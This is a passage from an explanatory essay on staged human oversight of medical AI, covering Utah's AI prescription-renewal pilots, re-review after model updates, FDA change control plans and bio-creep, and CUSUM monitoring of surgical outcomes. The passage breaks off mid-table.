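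The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out physician review of prescription renewals in phases. The parties signed it in October 2025, though it is titled a draft. In the first phase, a physician checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In the third, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

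Press accounts differ from this text. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts the first gate at 250 renewals for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. The first gate has changed since the signing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move to the second phase.

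This made the gate much stronger. With 250 patients spread over 190 medicines, each medicine would get little more than one check on average, so the system could have started renewing some drugs alone before a physician had checked any of its decisions about them. Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the gate a little, because a patient with four prescriptions counts four times and one missed kidney problem could make all four renewals wrong.

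Utah has since approved other pilots. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's system, which the state announced in October 2026, goes further by issuing first prescriptions for acne, but only for topical treatments such as creams. The stages for Legion come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and those for Nolla from the office's FAQ and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

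| Pilot | Physician checks before sending | Physician checks afterwards | Later checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medicine group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | None in the signed agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients | Regular samples | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

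Nolla's first stage has the tightest supervision, since two independent physicians must approve each prescription. For the later stages, ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews followed by weekly samples, but the state's general description of such pilots lists weekly reviews followed by monthly samples of at least 10%. Two other pilots, August AI for renewals and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October.

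Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no level it must reach. The state therefore has to decide what is good enough after it has seen the results. Legion's rule is clearer, but a system can still pass partly by luck. The rule requires agreement on over 98% of 250 requests, which allows up to four disagreements, and a system whose true agreement rate was only 97% would pass about 13% of the time.

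The acne gate also requires that the system miss no hard stops, which are conditions such as pregnancy that must block an automatic prescription. Suppose 10 of the first 100 patients have such a condition and the system catches all 10. Only those 10 patients test the safeguard, so the system could still miss up to 26% of hard stops. Developers could get a much better estimate by also running the system on hundreds of invented patients with these conditions.

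### What agreement with physicians measures

In May 2026, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

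The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because second physicians reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned. Out of every 100 recommendations, the first physician questioned 9, and the second agreed with the AI on about 6 of those. If second physicians had also checked the other 91, they would probably have questioned some of them. The state's choice of figure also matters, because 91% would fail both Legion's and Nolla's pass marks, while 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's.

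The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about something important, or a patient left it out, the physician might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI did. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the example of levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on Doctronic's list that requires blood tests for safe use. Researchers it cites found no public evidence that the system can see patients' test results.

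In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor to moderate at most. Physicians were checking every prescription before it went out, so this record can't show what would have happened if the AI had worked alone.

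It may also miss some harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who starts bleeding will probably go to a hospital and may never tell Doctronic. A stronger gate would require the company to contact patients a month or two after each renewal and ask what happened.

The most recent published figures cover January to September and come from Nonalgorithmic's summary of data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. If the AI completed all the reviewed renewals, those 13 are more than 2% of them.

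Doctronic says it has had no adverse events. Even if that is right, a serious-harm rate of up to 0.5% would still be plausible after 600 renewals without one. If only renewals that the AI completed count toward the new gate, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by the end of September.

### Who decides that a gate should open

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had made it. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the board's members were worried about side effects and drug interactions, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

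The state refused. In a reply quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), it argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every refill decision. The state added that the law had not required it to consult the board. Its safety argument was reasonable for the first phase, but it can't justify starting the second, when patients get their medicine before a physician reviews the decision.

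The state then set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed extra checks for riskier medicines. Before renewing a blood thinner, for example, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding and pass any positive answer to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and a visit to a physician after about 90 days.

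The memorandum also acknowledged that patients who choose to use Doctronic may differ from others in unknown ways. This limits what each gate in the pilot can prove. If the first users are mostly healthy people who are comfortable with chatbots, physicians may agree with the AI more often than they would for later patients.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, although Nonalgorithmic reports that it relies on ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the new programme would include outside evaluators. According to the state, audit firms and academic health organisations will examine records of the systems'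 decisions and try to break their safeguards.

Outside evaluators would help most if they could choose which cases to review. They could pick a random sample of the AI's cases and give physicians the patients' full medical records without the AI's decisions. This would remove the advantage of sending only doubtful cases to a second reviewer, and it would catch mistakes caused by missing information. The evaluators would need the patients' consent and, for many patients, would have to collect records from several clinics.

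### New drivers

Graduated driver licensing has much better evidence about outcomes than IDEAL or Utah's pilots. A teenager first drives only with an experienced adult in the car. In the middle stage, the teenager may drive alone but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence comes later, and some places require a clean driving record first.

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 studies of these programmes for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Crashes among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5% in a programme's first year, and injury crashes fell by 21%. These rates counted all 16-year-olds, including those who didn't drive, so part of the fall may have come from teenagers driving less, which is one way the programmes are meant to work.

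Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) used fatal crashes in the United States from 1986 to 2007 to examine what happened as teenagers got older. They compared states with strong programmes, which limited both night driving and passengers, with states that had none. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the rate of fatal crashes was 26% lower among 16-year-old drivers but 12% higher among 18-year-olds. They estimated that the programmes were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 1,086 more at 18 over the whole period. For ages 16 to 19 together, the rate was 3% lower, with a 95% interval from 8% lower to 3% higher.

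Most states applied the rules only to drivers under 18. Some teenagers may have waited until 18 and started with a full licence, skipping the supervised stage. Others may have reached 18 with less practice at driving alone in difficult conditions. The study couldn't determine how much each explanation contributed, and it compared states that differed in other ways too. Still, an evaluation that stopped at age 16 would have greatly overstated the benefit.

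The same could happen with an AI system that prescribes drugs. If it handles only simple cases for a year, it may build up a clean record, but its developers learn little about how it handles hard ones. The first hard cases therefore need close supervision even if the record is clean. Anyone who evaluates the scheme should also keep counting harm until results level off, because a stage that only postpones harm looks successful while it lasts.

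### When a change should send a learner back

Passing a gate is evidence about the version that passed. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious. The AI had declined to approve 28 of every 100 requests, so approving that 31% would add about 9 approvals to the existing 72. About one approval in nine would then be of a kind the AI never made during the first phase, and the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover those.

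Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes to train the AI, but as signed, it has no clause that returns an updated version to an earlier phase. The acne pilot's rules do return a system to an earlier phase after harm. If a severe adverse event occurs, automatic prescribing must pause, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

Experience in surgery suggests that supervision should restart after some changes, before any harm occurs. When surgeons moved from keyhole to robotic gallbladder removal, the purpose of the operation was the same and the anatomy was much the same, but they had to repeat part of the learning curve with the new tool.

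Sending every change back to the first stage would be too slow. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or about 65 a month. Even if all of them had been in one group of medicines, reaching 250 would have taken almost four months. A company that updated its system every month would never leave the first stage, and it might put off useful safety fixes to avoid starting again.

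A better approach is to measure how many decisions a change affects. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and count the share, $d$, on which they disagree. If $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the two versions' rates of harmful decisions, then

$$r_{\text{new}} \le r_{\text{old}} + d$$

because the new version can add harm only where it decides differently. Suppose the versions disagree on 20 of 1,000 past cases. The new version's rate on those cases can be at most 2 percentage points higher than the old one's, and physicians can review the 20 changed decisions to see which version was right. If the versions agree on all 1,000, the rule of three still allows them to disagree on up to 0.3% of future cases.

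Testing a new version on past cases works only if those cases resemble future ones and the new version would have received the same information. Doctronic's chatbot interviews patients, and a new version might ask questions that the old records don't answer. For a similar reason, tests on recorded driving gave wrong results for some of the ContinualDrive updates.

The right response therefore depends on what changed. A new payment page or a faster server can't affect a medical decision, so the system can stay at its current stage. If developers retrain the model and few decisions on past cases change, physicians should review the changed decisions before the release and check a larger sample of decisions for a while afterwards. If a change makes the system approve cases it used to refuse, those cases should go back to review before sending, while the rest can stay at the later stage.

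A new drug, disease or group of patients should start at the first stage, as Utah now requires for each group of medicines. A system that interviews patients in a substantially different way should also start there, because its old records no longer show how it will perform. After a serious injury or a missed hard stop, physicians should check every case until the developers have found the cause. A rollback to a version that already passed its gate needs less testing if conditions haven't changed much since. Regulators could agree to rules like these in advance.

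A live learner changes in many small steps, so its developers have to compare it with the version that passed the gate. If they compare it only with the previous day's version, they could see 0.1% of decisions change each day and consider that harmless. After 100 days, up to 10% of decisions could differ from those of the version that physicians approved. Barez proposes a limit on how far a system can move from the tested version. Developers could apply it by pausing learning once, say, 1% of decisions have changed, until physicians have reviewed the changes.

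A record of harmless updates is limited evidence that a developer can safely give each new version less scrutiny. The rule of three applies to updates as well as to patients, so after 30 updates without a harmful one, up to 10% of future updates could still be harmful. Even that figure assumes the developer would have noticed a harmful update.

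## Approving changes before the system makes them

A regulator approves a medical device based on evidence about one version. If the company later retrains the software, or the software retrains itself, patients get a version the regulator never examined. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, explains that the rules traditionally required companies either to lock the software at approval or to apply again after each significant change.

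By the end of 2024, according to Carvalho, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,678 devices through its strictest route and received 53,315 applications from companies to change them, or about 32 per device. A system that changed significantly every month would reach 32 applications in under three years.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids these repeat applications, because the regulator approves the planned changes and their tests along with the device.

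### A plan for a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Suppose a hospital alarm estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results, and sounds when the estimate reaches 10%. A year later the hospital treats a different mix of patients, and only 7% of those with an estimated risk of 10% develop sepsis. Nurses get too many false alarms, so the alarm's maker wants to recalibrate the estimates every month.

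The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists what may change. Here it is a single number, $c$, which multiplies the odds of sepsis:

$$\text{new odds} = c \times \text{original odds}$$

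A 10% risk means odds of 10 to 90, or 0.111, and a 7% risk means odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. To turn the first into the second, the company sets $c$ to 0.68. The alarm still sounds at a new estimate of 10%, which now corresponds to an original estimate of about 14%. The plan keeps $c$ between 0.6 and 1.5, so the cut-off stays between about 7% and 16% on the original scale. The plan does not cover new inputs, new groups of patients (such as children) or changes to the model's weights.

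Recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, so it can't make the alarm better at distinguishing ill patients from others. It only trades false alarms against missed cases. When $c$ is below 1, nurses hear fewer false alarms, but the alarm may miss patients it would previously have caught.

The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, recalibrate the alarm, and test and release the new version. In this plan, doctors who can't see the alarm's output decide which patients had sepsis. The company then tests the new version on 600 sepsis patients whose records it didn't use to set $c$. The original alarm catches 510 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) is 85%.

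The plan allows a release only if the new version is very unlikely to have lost 2 percentage points of sensitivity or more. A version that had really lost 2 points would miss, on average, 12 of the 600 patients that the original caught. It would miss 6 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so the plan sets the limit at 6 misses. It also caps false alarms, for months when $c$ is above 1.

The FDA gives a similar example, in which a company retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within an agreed margin of the original device's. If a new version fails its test for a reason the company can't resolve, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version. The FDA also asks companies how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. To limit this problem, the sepsis plan could replace some of the 600 patients in its test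 set every month.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. One risk with the sepsis alarm is that it affects the data the company uses to recalibrate it. Suppose 100 patients set it off, 30 of them would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent 10 of those cases. The records would include only 20 cases. Recalibration would then cut the risk estimates by about a third, and the next version would sound later for the patients whom early treatment helps most. The reviewing doctors would have to judge which treated patients would otherwise have developed sepsis, and they won't always know.

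### How ten small losses add up

Suppose the plan compared each version only with the one before it. Nurses keep complaining about false alarms, so the company raises the cut-off a little with each update, and each increase makes the alarm miss one more in every hundred sepsis patients. Each update has a 61% chance of passing the test. A company that tried one every month would, on average, pass ten in under a year and a half.

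Sensitivity would then have fallen from 85% to 75%. Among 1,000 patients with sepsis, the alarm would miss 250 instead of 150, even though every update had passed. The limits on $c$ would eventually stop the decline, but a plan that let the company retrain the whole model would have no such limits.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this gradual decline "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, where a company may only have to show that its new drug isn't much worse than an existing one. In their simulations, bio-creep was frequent under simple approval rules that didn't control the rate of mistakes. They simulated modifications of any kind and didn't design rules specifically for systems that learn in use, which they left to later work.

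Comparing each version with the original prevents most of the decline. The table shows each update's chance of passing the sepsis test if the company submitted it.

| Update | Sensitivity | Passes against the previous version | Passes against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 83% | 61% | 4% |
| 3 | 82% | 61% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 75% | 61% | Almost never |

A 4% chance of approving a worse update is still too high if the company can keep trying. If it submitted an update 2 points worse than the original every month for five years, between two and three of the 60 would pass on average. Feng and colleagues therefore propose a policy that limits the expected number of bad approvals over a series of updates.

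For the sepsis alarm, the company could lower the limit from 6 lost patients to 3. Each bad update would then have a 0.2% chance of passing, and 60 attempts would average 0.13 bad approvals. The stricter test would also block more acceptable updates. One that lost only half a point would pass 65% of the time, down from 97%. Testing on more patients would block fewer acceptable updates, though a small hospital may not see enough sepsis cases for a larger test. Another of Feng and colleagues' policies controls bad approvals as a ratio instead of a count.

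The original version can also become a poor standard, because it is frozen and subject to drift. Suppose it caught 85% of patients when the regulator approved it but catches only 80% now. A new version that catches 79% would be close enough to pass, even though it is 6 points worse than the device the regulator approved. A plan therefore needs to set a fixed minimum as well as a comparison with the original version.

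*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, made under its predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. This was a batch update to a locked model, and the tests measured diagnostic accuracy, not patients' health.

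### What the law allows

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a company doesn't need a supplemental application for a change consistent with its approved plan. The FDA issued its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

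The guidance recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the company can test and that keep the device within its intended use. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the current one, which guards against bio-creep. The guidance isn't binding, and no company has to have a plan. But a company that departs from an approved plan will generally be breaking the law, and the FDA can have the device seized.

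The statute also protects against bio-creep. Companies bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, known as the predicate. If a device has been changed under a plan, the U.S. Code allows only the version from before those changes to serve as a predicate. Otherwise, a competitor could match its new device to a version that already performed slightly worse. However, Al-Faruque (2024) notes in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that an updated version can become a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later application. If reviewers accepted a small loss in performance at each clearance, the standard could still fall over several generations of devices.

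UK device regulations don't yet formally include PCCPs, although the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports their use. In February 2026, its AI Airlock programme, which explores how to regulate medical AI, held a simulation workshop where regulators, clinicians, researchers and companies discussed three real products. The workshop involved no trial on patients. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* presents the participants' views, which are not MHRA policy.

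The delegates strongly agreed that plans must deal with cumulative change. They wanted companies to track the combined effect of updates and to state in advance when it would require a new assessment. They also thought a plan should include only changes whose effects the company can monitor.

DeepX AI's Dermosight helps pharmacies decide which patients with suspicious skin lesions need to see a specialist. UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, so the tool could do worse for patients with darker skin without much effect on its average score. Delegates supported, in principle, plans for approving in advance the retraining needed to close such gaps. Another product, Eye2Gene, helps identify inherited eye diseases from retinal scans. As its developers add genes, the original test set will cover less and less of what the tool does. But if they update the test set, they also change the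 standard that every later version has to meet.

EU law takes a similar approach to planned changes. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets EU rules, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes has to be. A company can't yet be sure whether "We will retrain the model to improve accuracy" is enough or whether it needs something closer to the sepsis plan's limits on $c$.

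Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The sepsis alarm poses this risk when its warnings change the records used to recalibrate it.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

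The EU's separate law on medical devices assumes that a product stays the same after certification. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that the law has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring self-learning algorithms. The European Commission has proposed adding predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that these suit anticipated changes, not the open-ended learning of more advanced systems.

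China's regulator is stricter and doesn't allow a medical device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The company must lock the algorithm, and must register again if new training data changes its performance by a statistically significant amount, even if the change is an improvement.

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of those plans publicly listed the changes they covered and 83% described how the company would test them. For 28% of the plans, the public record lacked at least one of four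 elements that the FDA recommends.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that companies with different levels of experience could get plans approved, and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

The narrow scope of the plans may be one of those barriers. McCarty (2024) reports in *Industry dismayed by limits in FDA's draft guidance for PCCPs* that two trade associations objected to how few changes the FDA's draft guidance for devices in general would allow. Timing probably matters too, since the FDA didn't finish its guidance for AI devices until December 2024. Carvalho counted 15 AI devices with plans by the end of that year. If the two counts are comparable, about two-thirds of the 43 plans came in 2025.

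In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that a company that already sells a device also has to make a new application to add a plan. Applying is worthwhile only if the company expects to make several significant changes. Some of the 751 devices without a plan may not need one, so the 5.4% figure doesn't measure how many companies a barrier stopped.

No approved medical device is publicly known to change its own model without a person releasing the change. An exception could exist without outsiders knowing, because public descriptions of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are often incomplete. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review, describes most medical AI in use as effectively locked. The FDA's guidance does cover automatic updates, which it also calls "continuous learning", and recommends that companies set guardrails and discuss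 their plans with the agency early. But the evidence on PCCPs so far comes from batch updates and simulations, and doesn't show how a plan would work for a device that learns during use.

### An assistant whose changes nobody can list

The sepsis plan works because only one number changes and the company knows which errors to look for. Suppose the hospital also uses a general-purpose assistant that learns from clinicians' corrections as it summarises records, drafts letters and answers questions about medicines. Its developers can't list what it will learn. A correction to the style of a letter might also affect how the assistant describes doses.

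In one version of the FDA's patient monitor example, a company with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) retrains the monitor and discovers that it can now predict a patient's decline before it starts. The plan doesn't cover prediction, so the company must apply again before it can advertise the new ability. An AI assistant could gain new abilities with every update, though, and clinicians would start using them whether or not the company advertised them.

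The Airlock delegates faced a milder form of this problem with NHS Safe Summarisation, a tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' records. Its developers can change the model, the instructions it receives, the documents it draws on or its settings, and a change to one can alter the effect of the others. Delegates thought small changes to the instructions could fit within a plan, but that switching to a different version of the model usually could not.

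Regulators could approve limits on the assistant's behaviour instead of a list of changes. The developers could then change anything as long as the assistant stayed within those limits. The FDA is considering a related idea for the first approval of generative AI devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes a "competency-based approach" inspired by how hospitals and licensing bodies assess clinicians. A hospital checks what a new doctor can do, and can check again later, without listing everything the doctor will learn on the job.

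Such a scheme would need logs, limits on how far the assistant's own behaviour could drift, and rules for rolling back updates. The logs would record every change and which version produced each answer, so that the hospital could find the patients affected by a bad update.

To set a limit on drift, the developers need to know how much the answers vary without any update, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the approved version gives conflicting answers to 3% of test questions when asked each one twice. If the updated version's answers conflict with the approved version's on 5% of the questions, the update accounts for about 2 percentage points of that.

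A limit on the overall error rate can miss a serious fault in a rare task. If questions about one medicine make up 0.1% of the assistant's work and it starts answering all of them wrongly, the overall error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The developers could test each task separately, but by the rule of three they would need about 300 faultless answers per task to show an error rate below 1%. For 1,000 tasks, that is 300,000 answers per update. Another AI model could grade them, though the Airlock delegates warned that it might have the same blind spots as the assistant.

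Separate tests also produce false alarms. If each of the 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of failing a harmless update, about 50 will fail on average. The developers could require stronger evidence before counting a failure, but would then miss more real faults.

Clinicians may also check the assistant's work less carefully as they get used to it, and a plan that covers only the software would not address this. The Airlock delegates suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback, and treating weaker human review as a change that someone has to manage.

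Rollback rules should name the results that trigger a rollback, the version to restore and the person who decides. Outcome alarms could supply some of the triggers. For the assistant, the developers would have to restore its stored notes as well as its weights, or the older model might keep using the same faulty notes. The FDA also asks whether a company will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell patients if the results differ meaningfully. After a rollback, the same check could find patients who had received wrong results from the faulty version.

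Sometimes the safest earlier state to return to is one with no AI at all. The Airlock delegates doubted that hospitals could always do this, because staffing and routines change once a tool is in place. A hospital that has relied on automatic summaries for two years may not have enough staff to read every record in full. It could test this by switching the assistant off for a day, before an emergency makes that necessary.

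I think limits on behaviour are a reasonable way to control harms that someone has thought to test for, but it is unproven whether they would catch other harms. Even for medical devices with a narrow purpose, no published study has compared patients' outcomes under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with outcomes when companies apply to the regulator again for each change.

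## Monitoring outcomes case by case

Some harm appears only after release, so someone has to watch the results as they come in and decide when a few bad ones are more than bad luck. This is hard when there are few cases. A surgeon whose patients die at a rate of 4%, twice the normal rate for the operation, still has about a 29% chance of seeing no deaths in 30 cases.

### How a CUSUM works

To set up a CUSUM, the running total of evidence that results have become worse, a hospital chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. Suppose these are 2% and 4%. After each case, the hospital adds a weight, $W_t$, which is the logarithm of how much likelier the result would be at the unacceptable rate:

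$$W_t = \ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} \approx +0.69 \text{ for a failure}, \qquad W_t = \ln\frac{0.96}{0.98} \approx -0.02 \text{ for a success}$$

The total after case $t$ is

$$X_t = \max(0,\; X_{t-1} + W_t)$$

and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold, $h$. One failure outweighs about 33 successes. With a threshold of 3, five failures set off the alarm if no more than 22 successes fall between the first and the fifth.

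The total never falls below zero, because earlier successes would otherwise offset later failures. After 100 successes it would be about −2, and the next three failures would only bring it back to where it started.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but allows more harm before a real alarm. The averages below are approximate and assume that the total starts at zero.

| Threshold | Cases until a false alarm, if the true rate is 2% | Cases until an alarm, if the true rate is 4% | Extra failures before that alarm |
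|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 960 | 170 | 3 |
| 3 | 3,300 | 290 | 6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 410 | 8 |
| 5 | 28,000 | 530 | 11 |

At a threshold of 3, a surgeon who does 200 operations a year would trigger a false alarm about once every 17 years, but could operate at double the acceptable failure rate for almost a year and a half before the alarm sounded. A hospital group with 100 such surgeons would have to investigate a false alarm about every two months.

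*Debate*, a simulation study of surgical charts, shows that a small increase in the death rate can take many patients to detect. When the true rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, only 32% of the CUSUM charts were over their limit at the 200th patient. A sudden run of deaths was much easier to detect. Where 10% of patients were expected to die, six deaths in a row put every chart over its limit.

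If an AI system has many users, its developers can detect a rise in failures quickly and still have few false alarms. For a system that handles 10,000 cases a day, they could set the threshold at 10. They would then get a false alarm about every 14 months and detect a doubled failure rate in around three hours, provided that somebody records the result of every case that quickly.

### Allowing for each patient's risk

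A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, therefore base each weight on the patient's own risk of death, $p$, estimated before the operation. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, the weights are

$$\ln\frac{2}{1+p} \text{ for a death}, \qquad -\ln(1+p) \text{ for a survival}$$

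If the patient's risk is 2.5%, a death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.02. If the risk is 54%, a death adds only 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43.

Steiner and colleagues tried this on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Without the adjustment, the trainees' death rate was 2.5%, against 6.6% overall, so they seemed better than their colleagues, and an experienced surgeon set off an alarm. With the adjustment, the trainees and that surgeon were all doing about as well as expected.

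Supervision also made the trainees' record look better, because when an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the centre counted the case as the senior surgeon's. The record of an AI system that hands difficult cases to people would look better in the same way if its developers counted only the cases it finished. They should attribute each case to the person or system that started it, and record any takeover.

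Risk scores can also hide poor results. Steiner and colleagues point out that the score they used leaves out how difficult a patient's coronary arteries are to operate on, because a surgeon could exaggerate this, knowingly or not, and then always seem to do better than predicted.

Many surgeons would find it easier to read a simpler chart that plots the deaths so far minus the number expected. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, recommend weighing ease of reading against statistical rigour. An alarm based on the simpler chart can be much slower to detect a problem. In Steiner and colleagues' calculations, it took an average of 485 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 215 for an alarm using the weights above, with the same rate of false alarms.

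### A surgeon who monitored himself

Marc de Leval, a heart surgeon at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, performed 104 arterial switch operations between June 1987 and February 1993. One of the first 52 babies died, and then seven of the next 16. He visited another hospital twice during this run of deaths, and after the seventh he stopped to retrain. He copied every detail of how a surgeon with very low mortality operated, and one of his next 36 patients died.

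de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures*, worked out afterwards when a CUSUM would have warned him. With 2% as the acceptable death rate and 5% as the unacceptable one, he could have been 80% sure that his results had worsened after patient 59, and 95% sure after patient 64. The 2% and 4% weights above, with a threshold of 3, also give an alarm at patient 64. Two more babies died between that point and his retraining.

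Tracking near misses as well as deaths would have warned the surgeon sooner. De Leval and colleagues counted a near miss when a baby had to go back on the heart-lung machine after the team had tried to take the baby off. A chart of both would have reached the 80% level at patient 49, before the first death in the run, and the 95% level at patient 59.

Chance probably doesn't explain the run. If the true death rate had been 10%, the probability of seven deaths in 16 patients would have been 0.0004, though that figure is somewhat too low because the researchers chose those 16 patients after seeing the deaths. The recorded risk factors explained only about half the extra risk. One was that de Leval used a particular drug less often after his visits to the other hospital, and the drug seemed to protect his own patients. Copying part of another surgeon's method may therefore have made his results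 worse.

His results after retraining are encouraging, but a surgeon's results often improve after a very bad run even without retraining. Some babies still had to go back on the machine, although none of those babies died.

At Bristol Royal Infirmary, children's heart surgery continued for years despite poor results, which led to a public inquiry. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) examined how early a statistical test could have given a warning. With reasonable settings, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart operations was available, about four years before the end of the period studied. The researchers chose the settings with hindsight, so the date is approximate. A lack of data was not the obstacle, since the inquiry found that the hospital's clinicians had their own records and the national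 register at the time.

### A trial of control charts in France

The best evidence that monitoring reduces harm comes from a randomised trial of 40 surgical departments in France, *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020). Twenty departments received charts of their own results, and the other 20 carried on as usual. The trial compared outcomes for 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery in 2014–15, before the charts were introduced, or in 2017–18, while the 20 departments were using them.

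The charts were simpler than a CUSUM. They showed the quarterly rate of each kind of bad outcome against the hospital's own average. A rate more than three standard deviations from the average counted as a signal, and so did rates more than two standard deviations away in two out of three successive quarters.

A surgeon and a colleague ran the programme in each department. They put the charts up as posters in the operating rooms and held team meetings, about seven in two years, to discuss what had changed and why. They recorded an average of 20 changes to patients' care, and all but one of the departments introduced an improvement plan.

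The last column of the table compares the two groups' changes after adjusting for patients' risk. A figure below 1 favours the charts.

| Within 30 days of surgery | With charts, before → during | Without charts, before → during | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
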